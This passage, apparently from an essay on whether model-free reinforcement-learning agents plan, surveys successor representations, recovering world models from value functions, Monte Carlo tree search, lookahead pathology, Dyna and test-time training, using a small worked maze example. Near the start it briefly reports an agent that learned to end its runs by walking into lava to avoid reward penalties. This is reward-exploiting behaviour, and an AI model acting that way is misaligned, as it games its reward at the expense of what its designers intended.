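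Tests by Naderi and colleagues show that the network's estimates depend on the right combinations of features. This is weaker than their conclusion that the network has formed an implicit world model, because it could have learned that a diamond together with an iron pickaxe is usually followed by a reward without being able to predict the next state.

The agent also shows how closely learned values follow the reward function. In 69 per cent of 10,000 runs, it ended the game by walking into lava, which avoided the penalties of dying slowly from hunger or thirst. Once it had collected most of the rewards, it had little left to gain by staying alive and would only lose more reward. Adding a penalty of 2 for dying stopped this behaviour.

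### Storing visits apart from rewards

An agent can avoid tying its values to one reward function if it learns where its actions lead separately from how good those places are. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the *successor representation*, which TD methods can learn. For each state and action, it stores how often the agent can expect to visit every other state afterwards, with later visits discounted by γ. In the form that *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) sets out, the agent recovers a Q-value by multiplying the expected visits to each state by the reward there and adding up the results:

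Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) · R(s′)

In the maze, going right from S brings 1 visit to B and 0.9 discounted visits to C, so its value is 1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 10 = 8. If the agent learns that C now holds only 2, it changes that one reward and gets 0.8, which is less than the 3.6 for going left. It then goes left without doing any further runs or generating any courses of action. *Successor Representation Active Inference* (2022) describes this ability to adapt immediately to new rewards without explicit planning, but notes that the method assumes a fixed policy.

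The assumption leads the agent to choose wrongly if someone swaps the contents of C and D. The agent learned its expected visits while going up at B, so it expects no visits to D after going right. It calculates −1 for that route and goes left, although going right and then down is worth 8. If it were at B, it would correctly go down, because M(B, down, D) is 1, but it doesn't take that later choice into account when choosing between left and right.

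The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how much the successor representation depends on the policy in a larger maze. Under a random policy, an agent can expect 5.97 discounted visits to a neighbouring state and 0.16 to a more distant one. Under the best policy for reaching the goal, it can expect 1.0 and 0.66. The successor representation, which holds less information than a model but more than a single total, therefore summarises both the maze and what the agent usually does in it.

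### When the rules are simple and the values are not

The argument from exact values assumes that the agent can store them. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) constructs problems in which a network of feasible size cannot store them. The state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Action 0 moves every digit one place to the left and drops the first. Action 1 does the same and then adds 1 in the Hth place, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever the first digit is 1, and a small penalty whenever it takes action 1.

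With γ = 0.75, H is 4. From 0.01100, action 0 leads to 0.1100 and action 1 leads to 0.1101. The extra 1 reaches the front three moves later and earns a reward. If the fifth digit had been 1, it would have moved into fourth place by itself, and adding another 1 would have turned it into a 0. So the best policy is to use action 1 if digit H + 1 is 0, and action 0 otherwise.

The best policy is easy to describe in words but hard for a network to represent as a function of the state. As the state rises from 0 to 1, the best action alternates across 2^(H+1) intervals, which is 2,048 when γ is 0.9 and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ when γ is 0.99. Dong and colleagues consider networks that compute functions made of straight pieces. A network with a single hidden layer of d units can produce at most d + 1 pieces. They prove that any such policy that earns at least 92 per cent of the best possible reward needs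 a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H, so a network of fixed depth would have to be impractically wide when H is large. The transition rule needs no more than three pieces for each action, so an agent that knows the rule can store it easily and work out the consequences when it acts.

The gap also appeared in randomly generated problems. Among 1,000 problems whose rules had at most four pieces, 8.6 per cent had optimal policies with more than 100 pieces. When Dong and colleagues made the rules fluctuate more, 68.7 per cent had policies with more than 1,000. On one problem, whose exact Q-function had about 40,000 pieces, a DQN with 16,384 hidden units had not found a near-optimal policy after a million runs. Two methods that learn a model but use it only to train a network also failed. When choosing actions, they still depended on a network that could not represent the answer.

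Zhu, Huang and Russell proved a similar result for logical circuits in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In simulated robot tasks, they also found that networks had consistently lower error when approximating the transitions and rewards than when approximating the optimal Q-function. A planner with a simple model saves memory but may have to search for a very long time. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes problems with simple rules and rewards in which computing the optimal policy is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

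It is also unclear how often real tasks are like this. Dong and colleagues looked for the gap in several realistic tasks, including a simulated humanoid and a robot hand turning a cube, and did not find it. With enough training, sufficiently large networks matched the best known performance. Adding a planner sped up learning but did not improve performance once learning had converged, as one would expect if the values were nearly exact by then. An accurate model can also be much more complicated than the Q-function, if the world is full of detail that has no effect on reward.

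### Recovering the map from the values

Where an agent does have accurate values, they may contain much more about the world than their form suggests. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, rearranges the Bellman equation for a world without chance events:

V(s′) = (Q(s, a) − r) / γ

For "right" at S, this gives (8 + 1) / 0.9 = 10, and B is the only state with a value of 10. For "left" it gives 4, which is the value of A. Someone who knows the rewards and the discount factor can therefore work out where both passages lead without entering the maze. The method fails for "up" at B because it gives (10 − 10) / 0.9 = 0, and C, D and E all have a value of 0 once the run has ended. Adamczyk suggests using several value functions and keeping only the states that are consistent with all of them.

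Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, take this much further. They assign each reward to the state the agent enters, so each possible next state has a total of r + γV(s′). In the maze, these totals are 10 for C, 8 for B, 7.2 for S, 4 for E, 3.6 for A and 0 for D. The totals all differ, and each of the agent's five Q-values matches exactly one of them, so the Q-values and rewards together give the whole map. If E's total were also 10, these values would not be enough to tell whether "up" leads to C or to E. A second set of values, learned with a reward at C alone, would distinguish the two.

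Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite world without chance events, Q-values for one goal are enough to recover the model for almost any reward function, even if those values are slightly wrong. The exceptions include natural cases, such as a maze whose only reward is at the goal, where all states at the same distance from the goal have the same value. When actions have chance results, each goal provides one equation and each possible next state adds an unknown probability. Recovering the model then generally takes as many goals as there are states, though fewer are enough if each action can lead to only a few states. Values for many policies and discount factors generally can't replace additional goals.

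Letcher and colleagues also provide *P-learning*, which reverses Q-learning. It keeps the Q-values fixed and adjusts a candidate model until the two satisfy the Bellman equation as closely as possible. They tested it on Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, after training agents on only four goals, all fingertip positions. The learned Q-values were only roughly right, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the recovered model's error was 0.00012. They then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model. These policies did nearly as well as possible at reaching a point twice as far away, reaching a particular pair of joint angles, and turning the joints at a particular speed, although none of the training goals involved speed.

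In a second task, where a car has to get up a hill, agents trained on positions and agents trained on speeds yielded models about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth, so the models shared most of their remaining error. Among Reacher agents with networks of different sizes, those that earned more reward tended to have more accurate models (the rank correlation between reward and model error was −0.98).

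These results don't contradict those of Dong and colleagues, who studied whether a network can represent accurate values, not what can be recovered from the values an agent has. Letcher and colleagues do not cover worlds that the agent sees only in part, or agents that learn no Q-values, and they have not tested P-learning in very large finite environments. So we can't yet assume that anyone could recover the rules of a video game from a DQN trained only on the game's score.

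Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, need only an agent's behaviour. They consider agents that accept many different goals, including sequences of up to n sub-goals, and whose chance of success is never less than 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that anyone who can observe the policy of such an agent can estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

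√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The error is at most 0.1 for a perfect agent when the depth is 51 sub-goals and the probability is one half. For an agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible agent, the same guarantee requires a depth of 101.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a door sometimes sticks, and the agent can aim for it to open either at most 30 times in 100 pushes or more than 30 times. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome, so its choice shows roughly whether the probability of the door opening is above or below 30 per cent. Repeating the choice with other numbers narrows the estimate. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered accurate models on average, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

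Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This conclusion depends on the range of goals the agent has. They also prove that if an agent's goals all concern the next state, its policy may contain no information about the transition probabilities, even if the agent is perfect. An agent that always goes right and then up in the maze has one goal, so the theorem does not apply to it either. The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses this restriction.

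### Containing a model and consulting it

In all these results, "containing" a model means that someone could recover it from the agent's values or policy. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves that a model exists, not that the agent uses it for planning. Similarly, a tide table contains information about the moon's orbit, but a sailor can look up the time of high water without calculating that orbit.

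*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) distinguishes a model from the planner that queries it, for example about what would follow from a series of moves. The agent with five Q-values makes no such queries. If C is empty, a researcher who has recovered the map from those values can calculate that going right is worth −1 and going left is worth 3.6. The agent will still go right, because it only compares its Q-values of 8 and 3.6. Similarly, the Reacher agents' Q-values contained enough information to control the speed of the joints, but researchers had to extract a model from them and train new policies in it to do so.

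An agent with a separate world model won't necessarily use it well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) describes an agent that decides at each step whether to try an action in a simulator or take it in the real environment. The simulator's prediction is added to the agent's record, so the agent can use it in later decisions. As the title indicates, current agents fail to use the simulator for foresight.

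## Working out what search adds to learned values

An agent with exact Q-values gains nothing by searching, so search can help only where the learned values are wrong. Suppose that the agent in the small maze has been to B once. It went up, received the 10 at C and, with a learning rate of 0.3, raised its estimate for B from 0 to 3. Its estimate for A is right, at 4. It also remembers the layout and the rewards accurately, so it has an exact model. If it looks one step ahead from S, it gets

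Left: 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6

Right: −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7

and goes left. If it also *expands* B, which means generating the states that can follow it, it finds that going up brings 10. "Right" is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so the agent goes right and ends up 4.4 better off.

The extra step used no new experience. After the first visit, the agent's model contained the 10, but its estimate for B reflected only part of it. Without search, the agent would need two more visits to B before it valued "right" above "left". Because it would prefer "left" until then, it would make those visits only when exploring.

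### How much each further step can help

If the model is exact and no value estimate is off by more than ε, we can put an upper bound on the agent's loss. Suppose two sets of estimates differ by at most ε in any state, and we use each to look one step ahead. The rewards are the same in both calculations and the estimates are multiplied by γ, so the totals for any action differ by at most γε. Picking the largest total can't widen the gap, and each further step multiplies the bound by γ again. Looking ahead leaves the true values unchanged, so if one of the sets is the true values, n steps of lookahead estimate the value of every first action to within γⁿε. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) gives a short proof of this kind for games.

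At worst, then, the agent underrates the best action by γⁿε, overrates another by the same amount, and loses 2γⁿε by taking it. It may make a similar mistake at every later move, with the losses discounted, so in total it loses at most

2γⁿε (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γⁿε / (1 − γ)

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, credit the case n = 1 to Singh and Yee. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the limit is 18 for one step, about 7.0 for ten and about 2.4 for twenty. But a full tree with b actions in each state has bⁿ leaves. With two actions, it has 1,024 leaves at ten steps and more than a million at twenty, and halving the limit takes about seven more steps, or 128 times as many leaves.

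The limit is for the worst case and can be far too pessimistic. The error of 7 at B gives a limit of 126, in a maze where no run earns more than 10. The limit also gives no guarantee for programs that play chess or Go without discounting, because γ is then 1 and an error does not shrink as the search goes deeper. Whether deeper search helps such a program depends on the game and on how the program evaluates positions.

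### Monte Carlo tree search

A full tree includes a great many lines that no sensible agent would follow. With *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), a program instead adds one state at a time, mostly along lines that look promising. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe the cycle, which the program repeats until it has used up its budget:

1. Selection: starting from the present state, it follows the existing tree downwards, taking the action with the highest score each time.
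2. Expansion: when it reaches a state that is not in the tree, it adds it.
3. Evaluation: it estimates the value of the new state, with a learned value network or by playing random moves from there to the end (a *rollout*). If the game is already over, it uses the true result.
4. Backup: it includes this result in the running average of every action on the path.

In the most widely used version, known as UCT, an action's score is its average result plus a bonus of c√(log N / n). N is the number of visits to the current state, n is the number of visits to the state that the action leads to, and the constant c sets how much the program explores. AlphaZero scores actions by a different formula:

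Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average result of the action so far, N(s, a) is how often the search has chosen it, N(s) is how often the search has chosen any action at s, and P(s, a) is the probability that a learned policy network gives the action. (AlphaZero also lets c grow slowly with the number of visits.)

Suppose the maze agent searches from S in this way, with c = 20, a policy that gives every available action at S and B the same probability, and the estimates of 4 for A and 3 for B. It breaks ties by going left at S and up at B.

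| Simulation | Score of "left" | Score of "right" | Path | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 3.6 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 10.0 | B | 1.7 |
| 3 | 10.7 | 8.8 | A, E | 3.6 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 10.4 | B, C | 8 |
| 5 | 10.3 | 11.5 | B, C | 8 |

After five simulations, the search has chosen "right" three times and "left" twice. AlphaZero plays the action that its search has chosen most often, which here would be "right". With c = 5, the search would not find the 10 until the seventh simulation, and with c = 0 it would never try "right".

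The average for "right" is now 5.9 rather than its true value of 8 because it still includes the 1.7 from before the search had looked past B. Parr calls such values stale in the lecture slides *Tree Search*. With a large enough c, later results eventually outweigh them and UCT settles on the best action, but Parr notes that there is little practical guidance on choosing c. In the worst case, the time this takes grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes AlphaZero's search as shrinking the network's error by γ at each level. This is only roughly right, because the argument for γⁿε assumes that the agent considers every action and backs up the best total, while MCTS neglects most actions and backs up averages.

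### What makes a search dynamic

Cannell objected that learned values cannot "dynamically" explore new parts of the state tree. A search is dynamic in this sense if where it expands next depends on what it has found so far. In the table, the fourth simulation returned to B because the search had visited it only once, and the fifth returned because the fourth had found the 10. A program that always builds the full tree to ten steps also searches, but not dynamically. A dynamic search adds new branches to the tree, but the model could already generate them.

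The amount of search can also depend on what the search finds. In *Dynamic Thinker*, Wang (2025) calls computation static if the designer fixes the amount for each decision before the episode begins, semi-dynamic if the program fixes it just before planning a decision, and dynamic if it can depend on the state of the planning. AlphaZero's search was static in training, at 800 steps a move, and semi-dynamic in matches, where it used a twentieth of the remaining time for each move.

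Thinker is an agent that learns by reinforcement which branch of its search tree to visit next. Wang added an action that ends the search. Each search step carried a small penalty. The agent had to pack a bag from nine items without exceeding a weight limit, and the best possible packing earned 1. With a penalty of 0.002 a step, the modified agent earned 0.933 after penalties and searched for an average of 3.0 steps per move. The best version with a fixed amount of search earned 0.900 with 9 steps. The modified agent did better at all six penalties that Wang reports for this task.

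In a version with a bonus of 2 for a perfect packing, one wrong item at the start could lose the bonus, and the agent often used the maximum of 20 search steps on its first move. Without the bonus, it learned not to search on the first move and to search more later. In the bonus version, it did worse than fixed search when the penalty for searching was very small or very large. With no penalty, it scored 2.672 and fixed search scored 2.767. When the penalty was close to zero, the agent searched more but packed worse, so it had not learned to use the extra steps well. These are toy problems, but they show that an agent can learn when to plan by the same trial and error that other agents use to learn Q-values.

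### Moves worth exploring and moves worth playing

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had a value network that estimated the chance of winning from a position, rollouts that played positions out, and a policy network that predicted which move a strong human player would make. DeepMind tested AlphaGo with different components switched off, and it played much better with all three than with only the value network and rollouts. This is puzzling if AlphaGo's strength came from weighing consequences, because the policy network doesn't estimate consequences and the other two components already do.

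Part of the answer is computing time. A Go board has 361 points, so evaluating the position after every legal move could take hundreds of runs of the value network, whereas one run of the policy network gives a probability for every move. The versions in the test had the same few seconds per move, so a program without good guidance had to divide that time among many moves. The test doesn't show how the versions would have compared if they had unlimited time.

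The policy also has a different role from the value network, because the moves most worth examining are not always those with the highest estimated value. Suppose that a safe move wins half the time. A sacrifice wins outright one time in ten and loses otherwise, and a short search would reveal which. The sacrifice is a bad move to play unchecked, but a program that checks it first and falls back on the safe move wins 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55 per cent of the time. A third move is known to win exactly 45 per cent of the time. It is much better than the unchecked sacrifice, but examining it is pointless because nothing the program could learn would make it better than the safe move.

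KataGo, a later Go program, trains its policy network to predict roughly what share of a search went to each move, which is close to predicting which moves are worth exploring. AlphaGo's network learned only from human experts' moves. Those moves are a good substitute, presumably because the experts had looked ahead before playing. Guidance about which moves to try first matters even in the maze. If the agent had tried "down" before "up" at B, it would have found the 10 in the seventh simulation instead of the fourth.

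So the program that best illustrates the power of search relied on a learned policy, which is much like a habit, to decide which moves to search. A planner with many possible actions also needs the kind of clever heuristics that Cannell contrasted with planning, ones that work in most situations. If training never taught the policy to suggest a certain kind of move, the search may not reach that move in time, even if it is a very good one.

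### Errors in the model, chance and hidden information

The limit of 2γⁿε/(1 − γ) assumed an exact model. Sikchi and colleagues add a term for a model whose probabilities for the next state are off by at most δ. With n steps of lookahead, the error in a plan's estimated value is then at most

δ (R · Σ tγᵗ + nγⁿV) + γⁿε

where the sum runs from t = 0 to n − 1, R is the largest possible reward and V the largest possible value. The last term shrinks as n grows, as before, but the model's errors accumulate. For γ = 0.9, ε = 1, R = 1 and V = 10, the formula gives:

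| Steps of lookahead | Exact model | δ = 0.005 | δ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 1.70 |

With a model that is off by half a per cent, looking further still improves the guarantee, though by less and less. At two per cent, the guarantee is best for a single step. Sikchi and colleagues conclude that lookahead pays when the errors in the values outweigh those in the model, which they expect when an agent has little data. In their simulated robot tasks, lookahead greatly reduced the experience that agents needed. (Their bound on the total loss divides by 1 − γⁿ instead of 1 − γ. The smaller figure holds for an agent that carries out all n planned moves before it plans again, whereas one that replans after every move can make a new mistake each time.)

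Chance makes the tree wider, since it must branch on each possible result as well as on each action. Parr therefore counts b as the number of actions times the number of possible next states. With two actions and three possible results for each, a tree ten steps deep has about 60 million leaves. A program can sample a few results instead of listing them all, but the tree still grows exponentially with depth.

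Hidden information causes a different kind of mistake. Suppose that someone tosses a coin before each run to decide whether C or D lies behind the upper exit from B, and that the agent cannot see which. Going right is then worth 3.5 on average, as it was when the agent chose at random at B, so it should go left for 3.6. A careless planner might evaluate each layout separately, find that the best route to the right is worth 8 in both, and go right. This method wrongly assumes that the agent will know the layout when it reaches B, and deeper search won't correct that assumption.

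### When deeper search chooses worse

Almost all researchers once believed that a program that looks further ahead in a game will choose better moves. Nau showed in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (1982) that this is false for a simple game that Judea Pearl had devised for another purpose. The board is a grid of squares, each randomly marked 1 or 0. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half, then the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square remains. If it is a 1, the player who moved last wins. The obvious way to evaluate a position is to count the remaining 1s.

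Nau calculated how often a minimax search picks the right half when only one of the two wins. With up to seven moves left, searching deeper tended to help. In longer games it did harm more and more often, unless the search reached almost to the end, even though the count of 1s becomes much more accurate as the game goes on.

A small calculation shows how errors can build up. Suppose that every position offers two moves, that a player who can win always has exactly one move that preserves the win, and that the evaluation misjudges one position in ten, independently of the others. Minimax uses these judgements as if they were all correct, so a single wrong "win" can cause an error at one level, and a single wrong "loss" can at the next. It misjudges about 17 per cent of positions after backing up values through two levels, and about 27 per cent after four.

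In most real games, neighbouring positions resemble each other, so their values are not independent. Nau's paper describes a closely related game without the pathology, and Luštrek (2008) found in *Pathology in heuristic search* that dependence like that in chess prevents it. Wide branching and evaluations with only a few distinct values make the pathology more likely. Nau also proved that, for evaluations with certain properties, it occurs in any game tree with enough branches at each position. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) reported in *When is it better not to look ahead?* that they found it in some parts of chess and in variants of the board game kalah, though not widely in real games. *Pathology in Single Agent Search* (2005) reports a case without an opponent, using a neural network as the evaluation in the eight-puzzle, where one person slides numbered tiles into order.

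Nguyen and Ramanujan looked for the same effect in MCTS. They generated games in which each position is a win for one side, and varied the *critical rate*, the probability that an alternative to the right move turns a win into a loss. They ran UCT on 500 games for each setting, with between 10 and 100,000 simulations. When the critical rate was 1, more search led to worse choices in every setting. At 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves per position and the exploration constant was large. At 0.5, it hardly happened at all.

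Nguyen and Ramanujan also proved that, at a critical rate of 1, UCT can fail in this way even if it evaluates every position perfectly. With two moves per position, about two thirds of the distant positions where the first player is to move are wins for that player, whether the first move was right or wrong. If c is so large that the search spreads evenly, the averages for the two moves converge, and the program chooses almost at random. A good policy network should reduce this risk by keeping the search narrow, though they did not test this.

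In chess, between 40 and 50 per cent of the positions the researchers sampled had a critical rate above 0.9, yet searching deeper was a key reason for the success of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. The critical rate varies between positions in chess but is constant in the researchers' games. They leave open whether the effect appears in practice, and advise anyone who uses UCT to plot the quality of its decisions against the amount of search before relying on it. The same advice applies to anyone judging a planner, because a longer search doesn't necessarily anticipate consequences better.

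### Planning without a tree

Cannell's description of planning as expanding a state tree fits chess programs well, but there are other ways to plan. Backward chaining, which works back from the desired result, can save a lot of work when there are many ways to go forwards and few ways into the goal. If every state offers ten actions but only two states lead directly to any given state, searching five steps forwards reaches up to 100,000 leaves, while searching five steps backwards reaches at most 32. However, the agent has to know which goal it wants, and reaching C doesn't show whether it was worth going through the cold water on the way. The agent still has to add up the penalties along the route and compare the total with the alternatives.

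A robot that can set each motor to any strength has infinitely many actions, so its planner cannot list them all as branches. Planners for such problems often use *trajectory optimisation*, which improves a whole sequence of actions at once. The planner of Sikchi and colleagues draws sequences at random, mostly near those that a learned policy suggests. It scores each sequence by adding the rewards its model predicts to a learned value for the state where the sequence ends. It then shifts the distribution towards the higher-scoring sequences and draws again. After a few rounds it carries out the first action, then plans again from the next step, starting with what remains of the old plan.

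A fixed sequence of actions can't depend on what the agent learns along the way. In the maze with the coin toss, suppose the agent does see the layout once it reaches B. No fixed sequence that starts by going right is worth more than 3.5, because "up" and "down" each find the 10 only half the time. A planner that compares only fixed sequences therefore goes left. A tree with a branch for each layout shows that going right is worth 8. Replanning at every step doesn't help, because it would only be useful at B and the agent never gets there.

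Pascanu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Learning model-based planning from scratch*, compared different shapes of plan in an agent that learned how to plan. The agent steered a simulated spaceship past five planets to its mothership and could imagine the effect of firing its thrusters before doing so. One version could only imagine different first actions, a second could only extend a single sequence of actions, and a third could do either, and so build a tree. The third version chose which branches to build and left out most of the tree. The second did better than the first, and the third did best, especially when it could imagine more steps. In a separate test, the first version imagined less as the penalty for imagining rose, and eventually stopped altogether.

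Byrnes and Cannell agreed that people seldom plan one time step at a time. Someone planning a train journey from London to Rome chooses a day, decides to change in Paris, and finds out the platform when she gets to the station. With three options at each of four stages, she has 81 plans to compare, whereas a tree of her individual footsteps would be far too large to search. She can also work out one stage in detail, such as a tight connection, and leave the rest vague.

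This weakens the requirement that a consequentialist expand the state tree. People hardly ever meet it outside board games if a "state" has to be the situation one time step later. They often meet it if a state can be "in Paris by noon", but the plan then depends on skills they have already learned. A traveller can treat "cross Paris" as a single action only because she knows how to use the Métro, and her estimate of how long the crossing takes may be a learned value from earlier trips.

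## Telling planning from fast learning

The traveller learned roughly how long it takes to cross Paris, then used that estimate in a plan. Cannell suggested a closer connection between learning and planning when he called planning "a dynamic few-shot extension to fast learning/updating the decision function". On this view, an agent that plans is quickly adapting its decision function, or policy, to its situation from only a few examples.

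Cannell did not develop the idea further, but its strongest form is that planning is learning from imagined experience, applied to the present state. An agent with a model can generate steps it has never taken and learn from them as it would from real ones. On this view, a tree search is brief training on a single position. The term "few-shot" fits only if we count real examples, since AlphaZero's search took 800 imagined steps for each move during training.

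### Learning from imagined steps

Richard Sutton put the idea into practice in 1990 with the Dyna architecture. After each real step, a Dyna agent corrects its Q-value for the action it took and records the step in its model. It then picks some other states and actions, gets the next state and reward for each from the model, and corrects their Q-values in the same way. *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence* (2011) quotes a description of this as generating imaginary experience from a world model and then applying model-free learning to it. The agent chooses its actions using only its stored values, so this is background planning.

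Dyna needs less experience than Q-learning but more computation. In a maze test in a 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, Q-learning needed 531,000 real steps to find an optimal policy and Dyna needed 62,000. But Dyna made 3,055,000 value updates, nearly six times as many as Q-learning.

A DQN similarly stores the steps it has taken and trains on them repeatedly, which is called *experience replay*. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) defines planning as using extra computation to improve predictions or behaviour without new data, and learning as making updates that depend on new experience. By this definition, replay can count as planning, so DeepMind's early Atari players were planning throughout their training, even though they are Cannell's main examples of agents that do not plan. The definition is useful for comparing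 algorithms, but it is too broad to support his contrast.

van Hasselt and colleagues also asked what a learned model adds to replay. If a model is perfect for every step the agent has seen, and the agent uses it only to imagine those steps again, the updates are the same as with replay. They therefore expected replay to do at least as well as an imperfect model used in this way. On 26 Atari games, they compared a replay agent with SimPLe, an agent that trains its policy entirely inside a learned model. After about 100,000 real interactions, the replay agent's median score was roughly 25 per cent higher, and it did better in 17 of the games. It had trained on 3.2 million replayed steps, while SimPLe had used 15.2 million imagined ones.

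Talvitie, Shao and colleagues (2024) warn that an inaccurate model can badly disrupt learning if the agent treats simulated experience as real. An agent needs some idea of where its model is reliable when it learns from simulated steps, but not when it learns from steps it has actually taken.

### A temporary memory for the present position

Dyna can simulate steps from any state in its model. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that it gives no preference to the agent's current state, though a program choosing a chess move should start from the position on the board. The same summary describes Monte Carlo tree search as applying Monte Carlo control, an ordinary method of learning from the results of whole runs, to simulated experience.

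*Sample-Based Learning and Search with Permanent and Transient Memories* (Silver, Sutton and Müller, 2008) describes Dyna-2, a Go program that combines learning and search. The program updates a permanent memory from real games and a transient memory from games it simulates from the current position. It clears the transient memory before the next game. It updates both memories with the same TD rule and adds their outputs to get a value.

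In the small maze, suppose the permanent memory holds the exact values, 8 for going right at S and 10 for going up at B. The agent then learns that C is empty and adds this to its model. With a learning rate of 1, the first imagined run to C stores −10 for "up" in the transient memory, bringing the total for "up" to 0. The second run stores −9 for "right", bringing that total to −1. The agent therefore goes left, which is worth 3.6. When it clears the transient memory, the total for "right" returns to 8, and the agent has to imagine the runs again.

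Dyna-2 played significantly better than UCT and achieved a higher rating on a Go server than any handcrafted or traditional search program. *Temporal-Difference Search in Computer Go* (2013) describes an even closer combination of learning and planning. The program simulated games from the current position and used TD learning to adjust the weights of a million simple patterns of stones. It built no search tree, but on a small 9 by 9 board it still beat a plain Monte Carlo tree search that ran the same number of simulations. One advantage is that related positions share patterns, so a simulated game that goes badly lowers the program's estimate of other positions with the same patterns, whereas a plain tree search keeps a separate average for each position.

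This is good evidence for Cannell's claim. The program uses a model to compare moves after the position is known, so it is planning at decision time, and all its information about the position comes from TD learning.

### Search as a change of policy

AlphaZero's search looks less like learning, because it builds a tree and chooses moves by a formula that people designed by hand. But Grill and colleagues showed in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) that the search approximately solves a problem of a kind familiar from model-free learning. It looks for the probabilities y(a) that maximise

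Σ q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(π, y)

Here q(a) is the search's current estimate for action a, and π is the policy network's answer for the state. The penalty KL(π, y) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/y(a)) is zero if y equals π and rises as y moves away from it. So the search favours actions with high estimates but stays close to the policy it started with. The weight of the penalty is

λ = c√N / (|A| + N)

where N is the number of simulations so far, |A| is the number of actions, and c is the exploration constant. With more simulations λ falls, and the estimates count for more.

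The maze agent's five earlier simulations, with c = 20 and equal probabilities for "left" and "right", can serve as a check. The search chose "left" twice, averaging 3.6, and "right" three times, averaging 5.9. λ is about 6.4, and the exact solution gives "right" a probability of 59 per cent. Grill and colleagues add one visit to each action's count to avoid dividing by zero, so the search's own distribution gives "right" (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 57 per cent. With 500 simulations and an estimate of 8 for "right", the exact solution would give it 91 per cent.

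*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) notes that the exact solution and the share of visits agree in the limit of infinitely many simulations. With few simulations, the difference can matter, because the exact solution reflects a very good position as soon as the search finds it, while the visit counts may need many more simulations to do so. Grill and colleagues built a version of AlphaZero that uses the exact solution, and it outperformed the original on Atari games and continuous control tasks.

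MPO, a model-free algorithm, updates its policy by solving a problem of the same general form, though it measures the distance between policies differently. AlphaZero's search does for one state roughly what MPO does for its whole policy in a round of training, which is close to "updating the decision function". The two algorithms use their estimates in similar ways, but AlphaZero gets its estimates by following possible moves with the rules of the game, while a model-free agent gets them from experience.

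### Training on the problem at hand

AlphaZero doesn't update its network while choosing a move, but some other systems do. Policy gradient search, for example, trains a policy network on games simulated from the current position, without using a search tree. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, can generate variants of a hard problem and train on them until it can solve the original.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, used reinforcement learning to train an openly available language model on a single problem. In their method, TTT-Discover, the model writes a candidate solution, usually as code, which is scored, for instance by how fast it runs. Training then uses the score to update the model's weights before it tries again. They ran 50 rounds of 512 attempts for around $500. On one competition problem, the fastest human solution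 took 1,371 microseconds on an H100 chip, and theirs took 1,161. They also slightly improved the best known bound for a mathematical problem posed by Paul Erdős, from 0.380924 to 0.380876.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to raise its average reward. TTT-Discover is meant to find a single excellent solution, so it maximises log E[e^(βR)], where R is the reward and a larger β gives more weight to the best attempts. Suppose one policy always earns 5, while another earns 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The second policy averages 1, but with β = 1 it scores 7.7 on this objective, compared with 5 for the first.

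TTT-Discover is also partly a search. It keeps earlier solutions and chooses which to work on next using a version of AlphaZero's formula that replaces the average result with the best so far. Its records therefore do not show that learning beats search. *CURIO* (2026) contrasts methods that update the policy during the attempt with searches that leave it frozen, and treats the two as complementary.

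The method also makes it harder to distinguish imagined from real experience. Running a piece of code is a real test, but a failed attempt does little harm and can be discarded. The attempts are real experience if each one counts as an action, but planning if the only action is submitting the final answer. This ambiguity doesn't arise for a rat in a water maze, because each attempt physically puts it in the water.

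### Counting the runs each agent loses

Learning and planning are easier to tell apart when the world changes. Suppose the maze agent has learned the exact values, 8 for "right" and 3.6 for "left", and someone then empties C. Going right is now worth −1, so each further run to the right yields 4.6 less reward than going left would. How many times the agent still goes right depends on its method and on how it finds out about the change.

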